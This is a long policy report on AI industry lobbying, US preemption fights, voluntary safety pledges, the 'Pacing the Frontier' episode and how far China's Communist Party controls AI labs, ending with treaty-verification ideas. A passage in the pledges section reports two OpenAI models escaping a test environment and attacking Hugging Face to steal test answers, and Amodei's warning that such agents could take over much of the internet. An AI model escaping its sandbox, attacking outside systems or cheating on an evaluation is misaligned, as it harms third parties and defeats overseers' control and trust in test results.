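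Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future wanted to defeat him as a warning to others. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's largest fight did not elect an opponent of regulation. Fortune (2026) noted in June that it was the only race the two camps had fought over directly.

After that primary the networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A month before the November election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had concluded that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Data centers were an issue in the campaign too, and Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". In November voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

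Some headlines exaggerate the defeat by counting cryptocurrency companies' money too. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and spent $74.7 million on it. But $64 million of crypto money went to a single Senate race in Ohio. AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing side across the nine races.

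Win rates, by contrast, can overstate what political spending achieved. When CNBC counted the primary results, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won and one had lost. Much of this success came from backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern in the largest crypto network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

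### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Companies' most persistent demand has been that Congress stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Some members later admitted they had not noticed the ban. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected to it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal money for broadband, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. K-12 Dive reports that opponents had argued the ban would endanger children online.

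The vote makes the companies look more isolated than they were, because by then the ban was certain to fail and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the ban, this time in the annual defense bill, but they could not get enough support. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with rules his administration considered onerous. The companies still needed Congress to override the state laws.

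Leading the Future then made the issue central to its election campaign. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The draft Great American AI Act revived the idea of blocking state rules in June 2026, and Trump was still pressing for it in August. But in November, Democrats won control of Congress while the super PACs supporting faster AI development struggled, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). By December, the three main AI bills all left stronger state laws in place.

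After seventeen months, the companies still did not have the national ban, despite the president's support. They had lost little, though, because no federal limit on frontier AI had passed either.

### What spending data can show

Blocking a law is easier than passing one. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources did not win much more often. On most issues nothing changed, which benefited those who preferred the existing policy.

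Blocking an AI treaty would take only 34 senators, so companies that could not find 60 votes to override the states might still be able to stop a treaty, particularly if many senators already distrusted China.

Money also seems to help people get meetings. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Members or senior staff attended three to four times as often when the request said that the local people coming were donors. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but an AI company that can explain its objections to a senator in person has an advantage over a citizen who cannot.

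Some access to government does not appear in spending records. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen to a White House advisory council on AI. The records are also incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules.

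Spending figures are therefore much better evidence of who cares about a policy, and how much, than of whether money changed anyone's vote. A senator who opposes a treaty after receiving help from Leading the Future may have opposed it from the start, and the group may have helped for that reason. To tell whether the money changed the vote, a researcher would need to know how the senator would have voted without it.

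### Why a president would feel a slowdown

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, reported in November 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. Its profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion. The AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on Congress, which Nvidia earns in less than three hours at that rate. If a treaty seriously threatened their business, the companies could afford to spend far more than they have.

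Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned roughly $500 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it connected to AI. That equals about 1.6% of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and the government's revised late-November estimate was higher partly because of business investment in AI.

AI investment's contribution to economic growth depends on how much it rises from the year before. Suppose it rises from $300 billion one year to $500 billion the next in a $32 trillion economy. The extra $200 billion adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth. If half of it pays for imported chips and equipment, which do not count as American output, the contribution is about 0.3 points. If investment then stays at $500 billion, it stops adding to growth. If it instead falls back to $300 billion, it subtracts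 about 0.3 points, leaving growth about 0.6 points lower than if investment had risen by another $200 billion.

That is a moderate loss for a president. In the economist Ray Fair's long-running model of presidential elections, each percentage point of growth in the election year adds roughly two thirds of a point to the vote share of the president's party. Losing 0.6 points of growth would reduce that share by about 0.4 points, which matters only in a close election.

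A fall in share prices might worry a president more. Anthropic has described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If both companies reached those valuations and a treaty then cut them by a fifth, investors would lose about $680 billion. Banks and cloud companies that had financed data centers would also lose money.

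These costs depend heavily on the kind of limit. If a rule slowed new models but let companies keep selling existing ones, the companies would still need chips to serve more than a billion users. MIRI's draft would do much more damage because it would stop every leading company's main line of work. A president would struggle to claim credit for the benefits of either, since voters rarely reward politicians for preventing an accident.

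Many voters, however, associate data centers with higher electricity bills and AI with lost jobs. A president who slowed AI might lose support among investors but gain it among some of the people who voted against data centers in November.

### How companies have kept their pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing models for safety before release and protecting their weights. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and her colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

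The researchers could score only what companies had published, so a company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. It might, for example, have good reason to keep its security measures secret. But a foreign government would also have only the public evidence to judge by.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four others, each promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By late 2025 twelve had published one. Lily Stelling and her colleagues graded the twelve against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scored them between 8% and 35%. These criteria are stricter than the Seoul promise, so a company with a thin framework can score low without having ignored its commitment.

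The bigger weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, decides whether its models have crossed it and can rewrite the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that pausing would not help if its competitors continued.

That summer, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts thought this might meet the definition of "critical" risk in OpenAI's own framework, the level at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm that the incident met the definition. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved,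 a smaller precaution than the pause it had pledged.

### The pacing episode

The attack on Hugging Face led more than 1,200 staff of leading AI companies to publish a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier AI capability, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They feared that AI systems would begin designing their successors faster than people could understand them.

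In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must now slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a more capable group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

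Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the US and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not want them to stop training.

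Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Neither said what pace he would accept. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht noted that the industry had not even settled what to measure. A limit could apply to models' capabilities, to computing power, or to how a company divides its chips between serving customers and building new models.

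President Trump was the larger obstacle. By mid-September he had indicated that he was not interested, and at the end of the month he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Without him, companies faced legal risk if they agreed on anything among themselves.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell. The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and executives praising the same idea in public doesn't necessarily amount to one. Companies also have a well-established right to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

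A private pact to slow down would be much riskier under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to delay their models would have to show how their case differed from the engineers'. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. AI labs then lobbied on antitrust in Washington in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

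On September 28, Reuters carried a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only several weeks. The decision still shows that a company can hold back a flagship product without a government order. But on September 29, as Basu recounts, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed their own staff's safety concerns months before the company's models started attacking other organizations.

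The same day, Trump hosted the industry's leaders, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The companies had asked for help to slow down, but the accord lets them continue at full speed while auditing themselves more carefully.

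In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a five-part law to Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. Amodei described steps Anthropic had already taken toward these rules, but called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

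### Asking for rules or writing them

Supporters of the companies can point out that businesses seldom ask for limits on their main product. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, which wouldn't happen if they all slowed down together. On this reading, the staff who signed the statement were asking for a way out of a race that none of them could leave alone. This is more plausible because they came from bitter rivals and because Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* describes.

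Karpf, a political scientist, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares, and it wanted the government to require testing that it already did. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because they would work beside much better-paid staff whose jobs they might want. Amodei offers bank supervisors as the model, but they are backed by a government and the threat of fines.

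Karpf's argument is stronger for auditing rules than for a speed limit at the frontier. Auditing rules favor large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If it were $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. A speed limit at the frontier would hold back the leading company and give the others time to catch up, so Anthropic would be giving something up. But if its rivals also had to slow down from where they stood, the limit would preserve Anthropic's lead.

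The details of the bills will be better evidence than the essays of whether a company wants binding limits. If Anthropic supports a version that lets a regulator refuse its models and tighten limits without its agreement, it is asking to be bound. Its earlier draft, which Hashim considered weak, suggests that it is not. The position of Leading the Future's donors is clearer, since they have openly given money to push for lighter rules.

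### What an observer in Beijing could infer

An observer learns little about a company from a pledge it can make without giving anything up. Suppose 100 companies consider a pledge to slow down, and only 50 would intend to keep it. If 48 of those 50 sign, along with 40 of the other 50, then 55% of the signers are sincere, barely more than the 50% the observer started with. If signing also meant admitting evaluators who could publish what they found, perhaps only 30 of the sincere companies and 5 of the others would sign. Then 86% of the signers would be sincere.

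On that basis, the White House accord should do little to change a Chinese official's mind. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model and Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators should be more persuasive, because each company gave something up. But either company can reverse its decision, and shareholders may press it to do so if a competitor pulls ahead. Companies also cannot make promises about what the Pentagon does with AI.

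Beijing could learn more from what the US government has made companies do. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But over the following two months, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These episodes are good evidence that Washington can stop a release when it wants to, but little evidence that it would keep doing so, because officials acted with few published rules.

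They also concerned releases, not training or internal use, which would matter to a rival at least as much.

Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's first proposal as fearmongering. They had some reason to be wary, because Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead, and to keep chips from China while talking to it about safety. The American companies most likely to defend a limit at home may therefore also be among those pushing hardest for the export controls that China wants removed.

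## How far the Communist Party controls Chinese AI labs

Chinese AI companies cannot pay for advertisements against a politician, and they have little hope of beating the Communist Party in court. The Party has many ways to make them obey, but in recent years it has mostly used its powers over AI to keep technology, staff and companies in China. It is not publicly known to have stopped any lab from training a more capable model.

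### Inside the companies

A Party committee is a Communist Party organization inside a company, university or agency. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organization wherever at least three members work, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate it.

In April 2018 regulators closed a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, which now also develops AI models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The episode suggests that Party organizations inside companies are more useful for passing on the Party's wishes than for enforcing them, since it was regulators who ordered the closure.

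A Party committee inside a lab could still report a banned training run to its superiors. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that greater involvement by Party members was associated with more open regulation of food safety. But most of a lab committee's members work for the lab, and they would lose money and status if it had to stop its main work.

The state also buys small stakes that carry special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a state-owned company linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, who had worked at the CAC. A director can ask about chip orders and training budgets that an outside regulator might never see. But the best-known golden shares are in companies that distribute news and video, and the state seems to want them mainly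 to control content.

### Models, staff and chips

Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it usually has to register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and pass a security assessment. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, a company had to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The standard's list of 31 risks includes inciting subversion and infringing copyright, but not a model escaping human control.

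In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive in the world and thinks they have not dramatically slowed innovation. This is good evidence that regulators can get labs to do detailed paperwork and testing, but weaker evidence that they could enforce a cap on training, which would burden the labs far more. Labs have to register only the services they offer to the public, so a lab can train a larger model for its own use without telling the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

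The government has begun to control foreign travel by some AI researchers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. The authorities were choosing people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026).

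By September the rule also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Regulations that took effect that month let officials stop citizens who have broken export rules from leaving China if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people these limits affect.

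Officials have told companies which chips to buy, but they had to accept an exception when Huawei's chips did not work for DeepSeek. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A month earlier the newspaper had reported that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

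### The Manus order

Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its Chinese workforce. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the NDRC did so in a one-line statement.

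*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the legal basis for the review was China's rules on foreign investment, which allow three stages lasting 15, 30 and 60 business days, or about five months in total. The reviewers can then clear a deal, attach conditions or order the parties to undo it. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks regulators disregarded the Singapore headquarters because the technology, the founders and much of the data came from China. Zhou points out that the United States has similar powers over foreign takeovers, but the Chinese government had another source of pressure. It barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by ThePrint.

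Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus said it would operate independently again (China Daily, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). The Chinese government reversed an American company's purchase of a Singapore-based one within eight months of the deal's announcement.

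Regulators had also told the Chinese AI startups Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American capital without approval, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026).

### The export draft

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16 officials published a milder draft, which would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The government would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defense or key infrastructure, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI,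 biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need permission to export some other technologies, such as designs for advanced AI chips.

The controls would exempt technology that developers have already made public, for example by releasing a model openly. They would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use one through an online service, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a new registration for open releases and overseas licensing within days, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television.

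Officials justified the controls partly by the risk of "misuse and abuse", according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). But the draft would do nothing to slow AI development inside China. A lab that keeps its researchers, code and chips at home can comply with the travel limits, takeover rules and export controls and still train the largest model it can afford.

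### What happened to Ant Group

The Party's best-known move against a technology company was halting Ant Group's share sale in 2020. Ant, founded by Jack Ma, ran China's largest mobile payment service and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. On October 24, Ma criticized China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators summoned him on November 2. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start. It would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any previous share sale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi had personally decided to halt it.

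Over the next year the campaign spread to much of the industry. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, Ant's sister company, about $2.8 billion. In July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. Later that month the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people that year.

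Xi could very probably halt an AI lab within days. The lab's investors could no more stop him than Ant's could, and the lab would be easier to close than Ant because it does not hold the savings of millions of people.

But the crackdown also shows that a company can grow for years before anyone stops it. By mid-2020 Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan ($240 billion) of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. Regulators had worried about this for years but could act decisively only after Xi took an interest. Ant had powerful friends, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that its investors included people linked to the families of senior politicians.

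Under the tutoring ban, the large companies closed their classes, but many parents hired tutors privately, often at higher prices. An AI ban could similarly close the famous labs but drive some of the work into smaller clusters that are harder to find.

The Party also relented when the economy slowed. In December 2023 regulators published draft limits on spending in video games, and Tencent and NetEase lost nearly $80 billion in market value in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website a month later, and the official in charge lost his post. In February 2025 Xi invited business leaders to a friendly meeting in Beijing. Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, both attended.

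### Many regulators, no frontier evaluator

A Chinese cap on AI would require officials who understand the most capable models and have the power to stop one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that no Chinese institution has both the expertise and the authority, though it finds much the same gap in the United States.

| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
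| CAC | Online content, data, model registration |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards |
| NDRC | Planning, data centers, some foreign deals |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, intelligence |
| Foreign ministry | International talks |
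| People's Liberation Army | Military AI |

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, is the body that foreigners most often treat as China's AI safety institute. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not, and it cannot order a company to do anything. In September 2025 a government standards committee published a framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The framework gives Chinese officials common terms for these risks but does not give them the power to stop a training run.

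Asia Society traces the division partly to Xi, who has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over the CAC. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science and technology policy, and two other vice premiers have related duties. This arrangement stops any one of them from becoming too powerful, but a dispute over AI may have to go to Xi himself. He could make a single decision, such as whether to close a lab, but he could hardly settle every argument about whether a company had counted its training computation correctly.

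The diplomats who negotiated a pact would have little control over how China carried it out. The foreign ministry cannot give orders to the NDRC, the CAC or the army. The Ministry of Commerce has more power, but Asia Society notes that the NDRC can overrule it in sensitive cases.

Companies can sometimes resist quietly. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, wants large technology companies to share more of their data. Asia Society cites reports that companies have resisted the agency's early efforts even to list what data they hold. An official trying to count their chips might meet the same resistance.

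Regulators may also be unaware of what the leading labs are doing. In September 2026 the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. If they had, two of China's most closely watched AI companies were sending Chinese users' data to an American rival while the government was tightening its controls on technology and data.

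### Campaigns and growth

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) describes enforcement of the AI rules as selective, uneven and organized in campaigns. In a campaign, officials concentrate on one problem for a few months, announce large numbers of enforcement actions, and then turn to another problem. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content.

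Enforcement campaigns work reasonably well against visible abuses such as fake videos, because officials can deal with new ones in the next campaign. They are poorly suited to enforcing a cap on AI training, since a lab can delay its run until officials lose interest.

The government also wants AI to grow. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Companies could pursue those targets with existing models, so the plan does not directly conflict with a cap on training. A cap would conflict more with the interests of local officials, whose careers depend partly on investment and growth. Some favor local firms, such as the speech recognition company iFlytek in Anhui province, and Guizhou has attracted many cloud data centers.

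Local enthusiasm for building data centers has already produced more computing capacity than customers wanted. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that, by some Chinese estimates, up to 80% of the country's new capacity was idle. Officials who had paid for these data centers might welcome a customer who offered to use the idle capacity, even one who wanted to avoid paperwork.

Beijing has put growth ahead of strict AI rules before. The Cyberspace Administration of China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required training data and output to be true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version in July required developers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

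### How much local officials misreport

A subordinate whose incentives differ from a superior's may not do what the superior orders. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The gap between orders and actions is usually hard to measure because the subordinate controls the records. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?*, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) measured it using China's air pollution data.

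Until about 2013, local officials could alter pollution readings before sending them to Beijing, and low readings helped their careers. The central government then installed stations that sent their data automatically, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone and colleagues compared readings from just before and after each switch. Changing the equipment would not itself raise pollution, so a sudden and lasting rise in the readings at the switch would mean that the old ones had been too low.

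They found that reported concentrations of PM10, a fine dust, rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic monitoring and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had captured only about 74% of the pollution. The gap was larger in poorer cities and in places with dirtier air. Old equipment may account for some of it, but faulty instruments alone would not explain why the gap was larger where officials had most to hide. People also searched online more often for masks and air filters after the change, which suggests that the false figures had kept them from protecting themselves.

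If a province understated its AI chips by the same proportion, it would have 35,000 undeclared chips for every 100,000 it declared. An undercount that size would make a strict training cap useless, though it is tolerable in an air quality report. If the 35,000 chips were all H100s, MIRI's arithmetic implies that they could reach its draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours.

Automating air-quality monitoring reduced cheating by local officials but did not end it. In 2016 officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of monitoring stations. The central government caught them, and a court sent several to prison the next year. Automatic meters on chips and power lines would probably also make it harder to report false data and easier to prove that someone had. But in Xi'an the central government wanted accurate data. Meters would be of little use to Washington if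 Beijing could edit the readings before passing them on.

### Where A Narrow Path might fail

*A Narrow Path* is a plan published in 2024 by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its first phase would halt the development of superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and require licenses for models above a certain size. In each country, an independent regulator could stop training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies.

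A 2025 critique examines how the plan might work given the incentives of Chinese officials and companies. It is more concerned with what would happen after China signed than with whether China would sign, and it identifies four points where the plan could fail.

The first is the independent regulator. China created a similar commission for electricity in 2003, but the planners at the NDRC kept control of prices, and the government abolished the commission ten years later. Ministries, provinces and companies could all put pressure on an AI regulator at once, and it might begin by overlooking a small error in a report. The critique recommends giving up on independence and asking instead for competence and openness, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Party-led regulators work alongside international inspectors.

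That is a sensible fix because China would never agree to a regulator outside the Party's control. There is also a nuclear precedent for a pause. Five days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, the Chinese cabinet ordered inspections of existing nuclear plants and suspended approvals of new ones until October 2012. But AI labs are private and compete fiercely, whereas nuclear plants are few, enormous and state-owned, and their operators gain from a reputation for safety. A lab might gain more from breaking a cap than a power company would from skipping an inspection.

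The second weak point is local government. A province could help its favored AI company by delaying inspectors or editing safety reports, as Hebei and Shandong did with pollution data. The problem eased when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, so the critique suggests that a treaty should require the central government to enforce it. It also proposes that an international body offer local officials equipment and training, officially to help them, but also so that the trainers could see what they were doing without accusing them of anything.

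Third, a lab might evade the rules on its own by training several models that each fell below the threshold, perhaps on smuggled chips, and then combining them. This usually achieves less than one large training run, so a cap would still slow the lab, but the lab could gain something. The critique cites Pinduoduo, a shopping company whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, as evidence that a company's own oversight may not stop misconduct. It proposes technical fixes, such as chips that record snapshots of a model during training. Chinese chipmakers would have to build these chips and Chinese data centers would have to leave the recording switched on, so the author suggests that Party committees could help if the Party cared enough about safety.

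The last problem is that Beijing's interests may change. China has a reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but that reason will weaken as its own chip industry improves. The suggested remedies are sanctions for leaving an agreement and rewards for staying, including advanced chips with built-in controls and a share of the profits from safe AI. Washington would therefore have to sell China chips that it now restricts. By the same reasoning, the United States has a weak incentive to comply from the start, because it already makes its own models and designs its own chips. The author concedes that the United States may be the larger obstacle at present.

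The first three problems concern the Party's ability to keep an agreement, and more central control would help with all of them. It would make the fourth worse, because a Party that could make every province and lab obey could also have them all break the agreement quietly.

### Enforcement or a quiet exception

The Party's power over the labs could make a Chinese commitment to limit AI either more or less credible. If Xi can halt a lab overnight, he can enforce an AI pact without waiting for a legislature or a judge. But he can also tell a lab to continue in secret, and no Chinese court would hear a complaint and no Chinese newspaper would print one. An American president could also order a secret program, but would find it harder to hide.

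Washington would also struggle to tell who was responsible for a violation. If inspectors found a banned training run in Anhui, it might be the work of the lab, the province or Beijing. The record of Ant, the pollution data and the Chinese factories that made banned CFC-11 suggests that the Party does not control everything, and that it would often be wrong to conclude that Beijing had ordered the run.

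The table lists some things outsiders could look for. The judgments are rough, and no single sign would settle the matter.

| Sign | If Beijing is enforcing the cap | If Beijing has made an exception | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines on small companies | Likely | Likely | Very low |
| Punishment of a favored lab or senior provincial official | Fairly likely | Possible, if the lab is not the secret one | Moderate |
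| Provinces drop targets for computing capacity | Likely | Possible | Good for control of provinces, poor for exceptions |
| Leading researchers stay in public view | Likely | Some disappear | Moderate |
| Declared chips match production and imports | Likely | A gap, unless records are false | High |
| Foreign inspectors choose which sites to visit, including military ones | Possible | Unlikely | Highest |

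Fines are weak evidence that Beijing is enforcing a cap on AI, because it gives up almost nothing by imposing them and could use them to hide an exception. Punishing a lab with military customers would be more persuasive, as would a published order from the Central Military Commission applying the cap to the armed forces. Beijing could ignore such an order, but many officers would then know it was not being followed, and any of them could reveal this.

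In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a few dozen leading AI researchers vanished from conferences and journals, that would be a similar warning of a secret program. China's travel limits have made absences from conferences harder to interpret, because a researcher who misses one abroad may lack permission to go. If Beijing signed a pact to limit AI, it could make its promise more believable by letting researchers travel again, although it would have to accept that some might not return.

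Choosing sites at random would help even if inspectors could visit only a few. If China declared 50 large data centers and inspectors picked 10 each year, they would have a 20% chance of visiting any particular one in a year and about a 67% chance over five years. An official planning an exception would have to keep the site off the list and divert chips and electricity to it from elsewhere, which a comparison of the totals could reveal.

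If Beijing refused to let foreigners into its military sites, that would not prove it was cheating, because an honest government might also refuse, as the United States probably would.

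## What each government and its experts believe about the other

A government that cannot see inside its rival's military sites has to rely partly on what it believes about the people who run them. The evidence for those beliefs comes from official statements, press conferences, essays and interviews, which can mislead because the speakers usually want something. An American negotiator who wants more inspections has a reason to sound suspicious of China, and a Chinese official who wants the US to lift its chip controls has a reason to make cooperation sound easy. Both also have to look firm to audiences at home.

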